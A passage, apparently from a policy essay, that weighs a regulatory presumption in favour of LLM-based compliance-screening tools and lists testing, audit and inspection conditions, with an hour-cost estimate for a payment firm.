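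One proposal is to approve tools only when several vendors offer them, to keep prices down. Having several vendors would not prevent the mistakes that models from different companies share. Under the same proposal, a regulator might also use an LLM to answer firms' questions. Its answers could then repeat a tool's error and give that error official approval.

These objections count against a presumption for merely adopting a tool. A narrower one could work if it came with the following assurance:

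- The regulator tests each version on cases that the vendor has never seen, with a separate miss rate for each kind of breach.
- Approval lapses when the vendor changes the model, until the new version passes.
- The presumption covers only the kinds of breach in the test, and only cases where the firm can show that all required records reached the tool.
- The firm keeps every run and lets an auditor with no ties to the vendor re-judge a blind sample.
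- Random inspections continue at firms that use approved tools, because suspicion and self-reporting won't reveal every false clear.

This assurance would use up part of the saving. Over six months at the payment firm, reading flagged requests takes about 1,000 hours, reading the sampled clearances takes 1,200, and the auditor's blind sample takes 200. The total is 2,400 hours, about a sixth of the 15,000 needed to read every request, not counting the cost of the software and the rest of the audit. A firm that cut the reading further would have less evidence to support the presumption.
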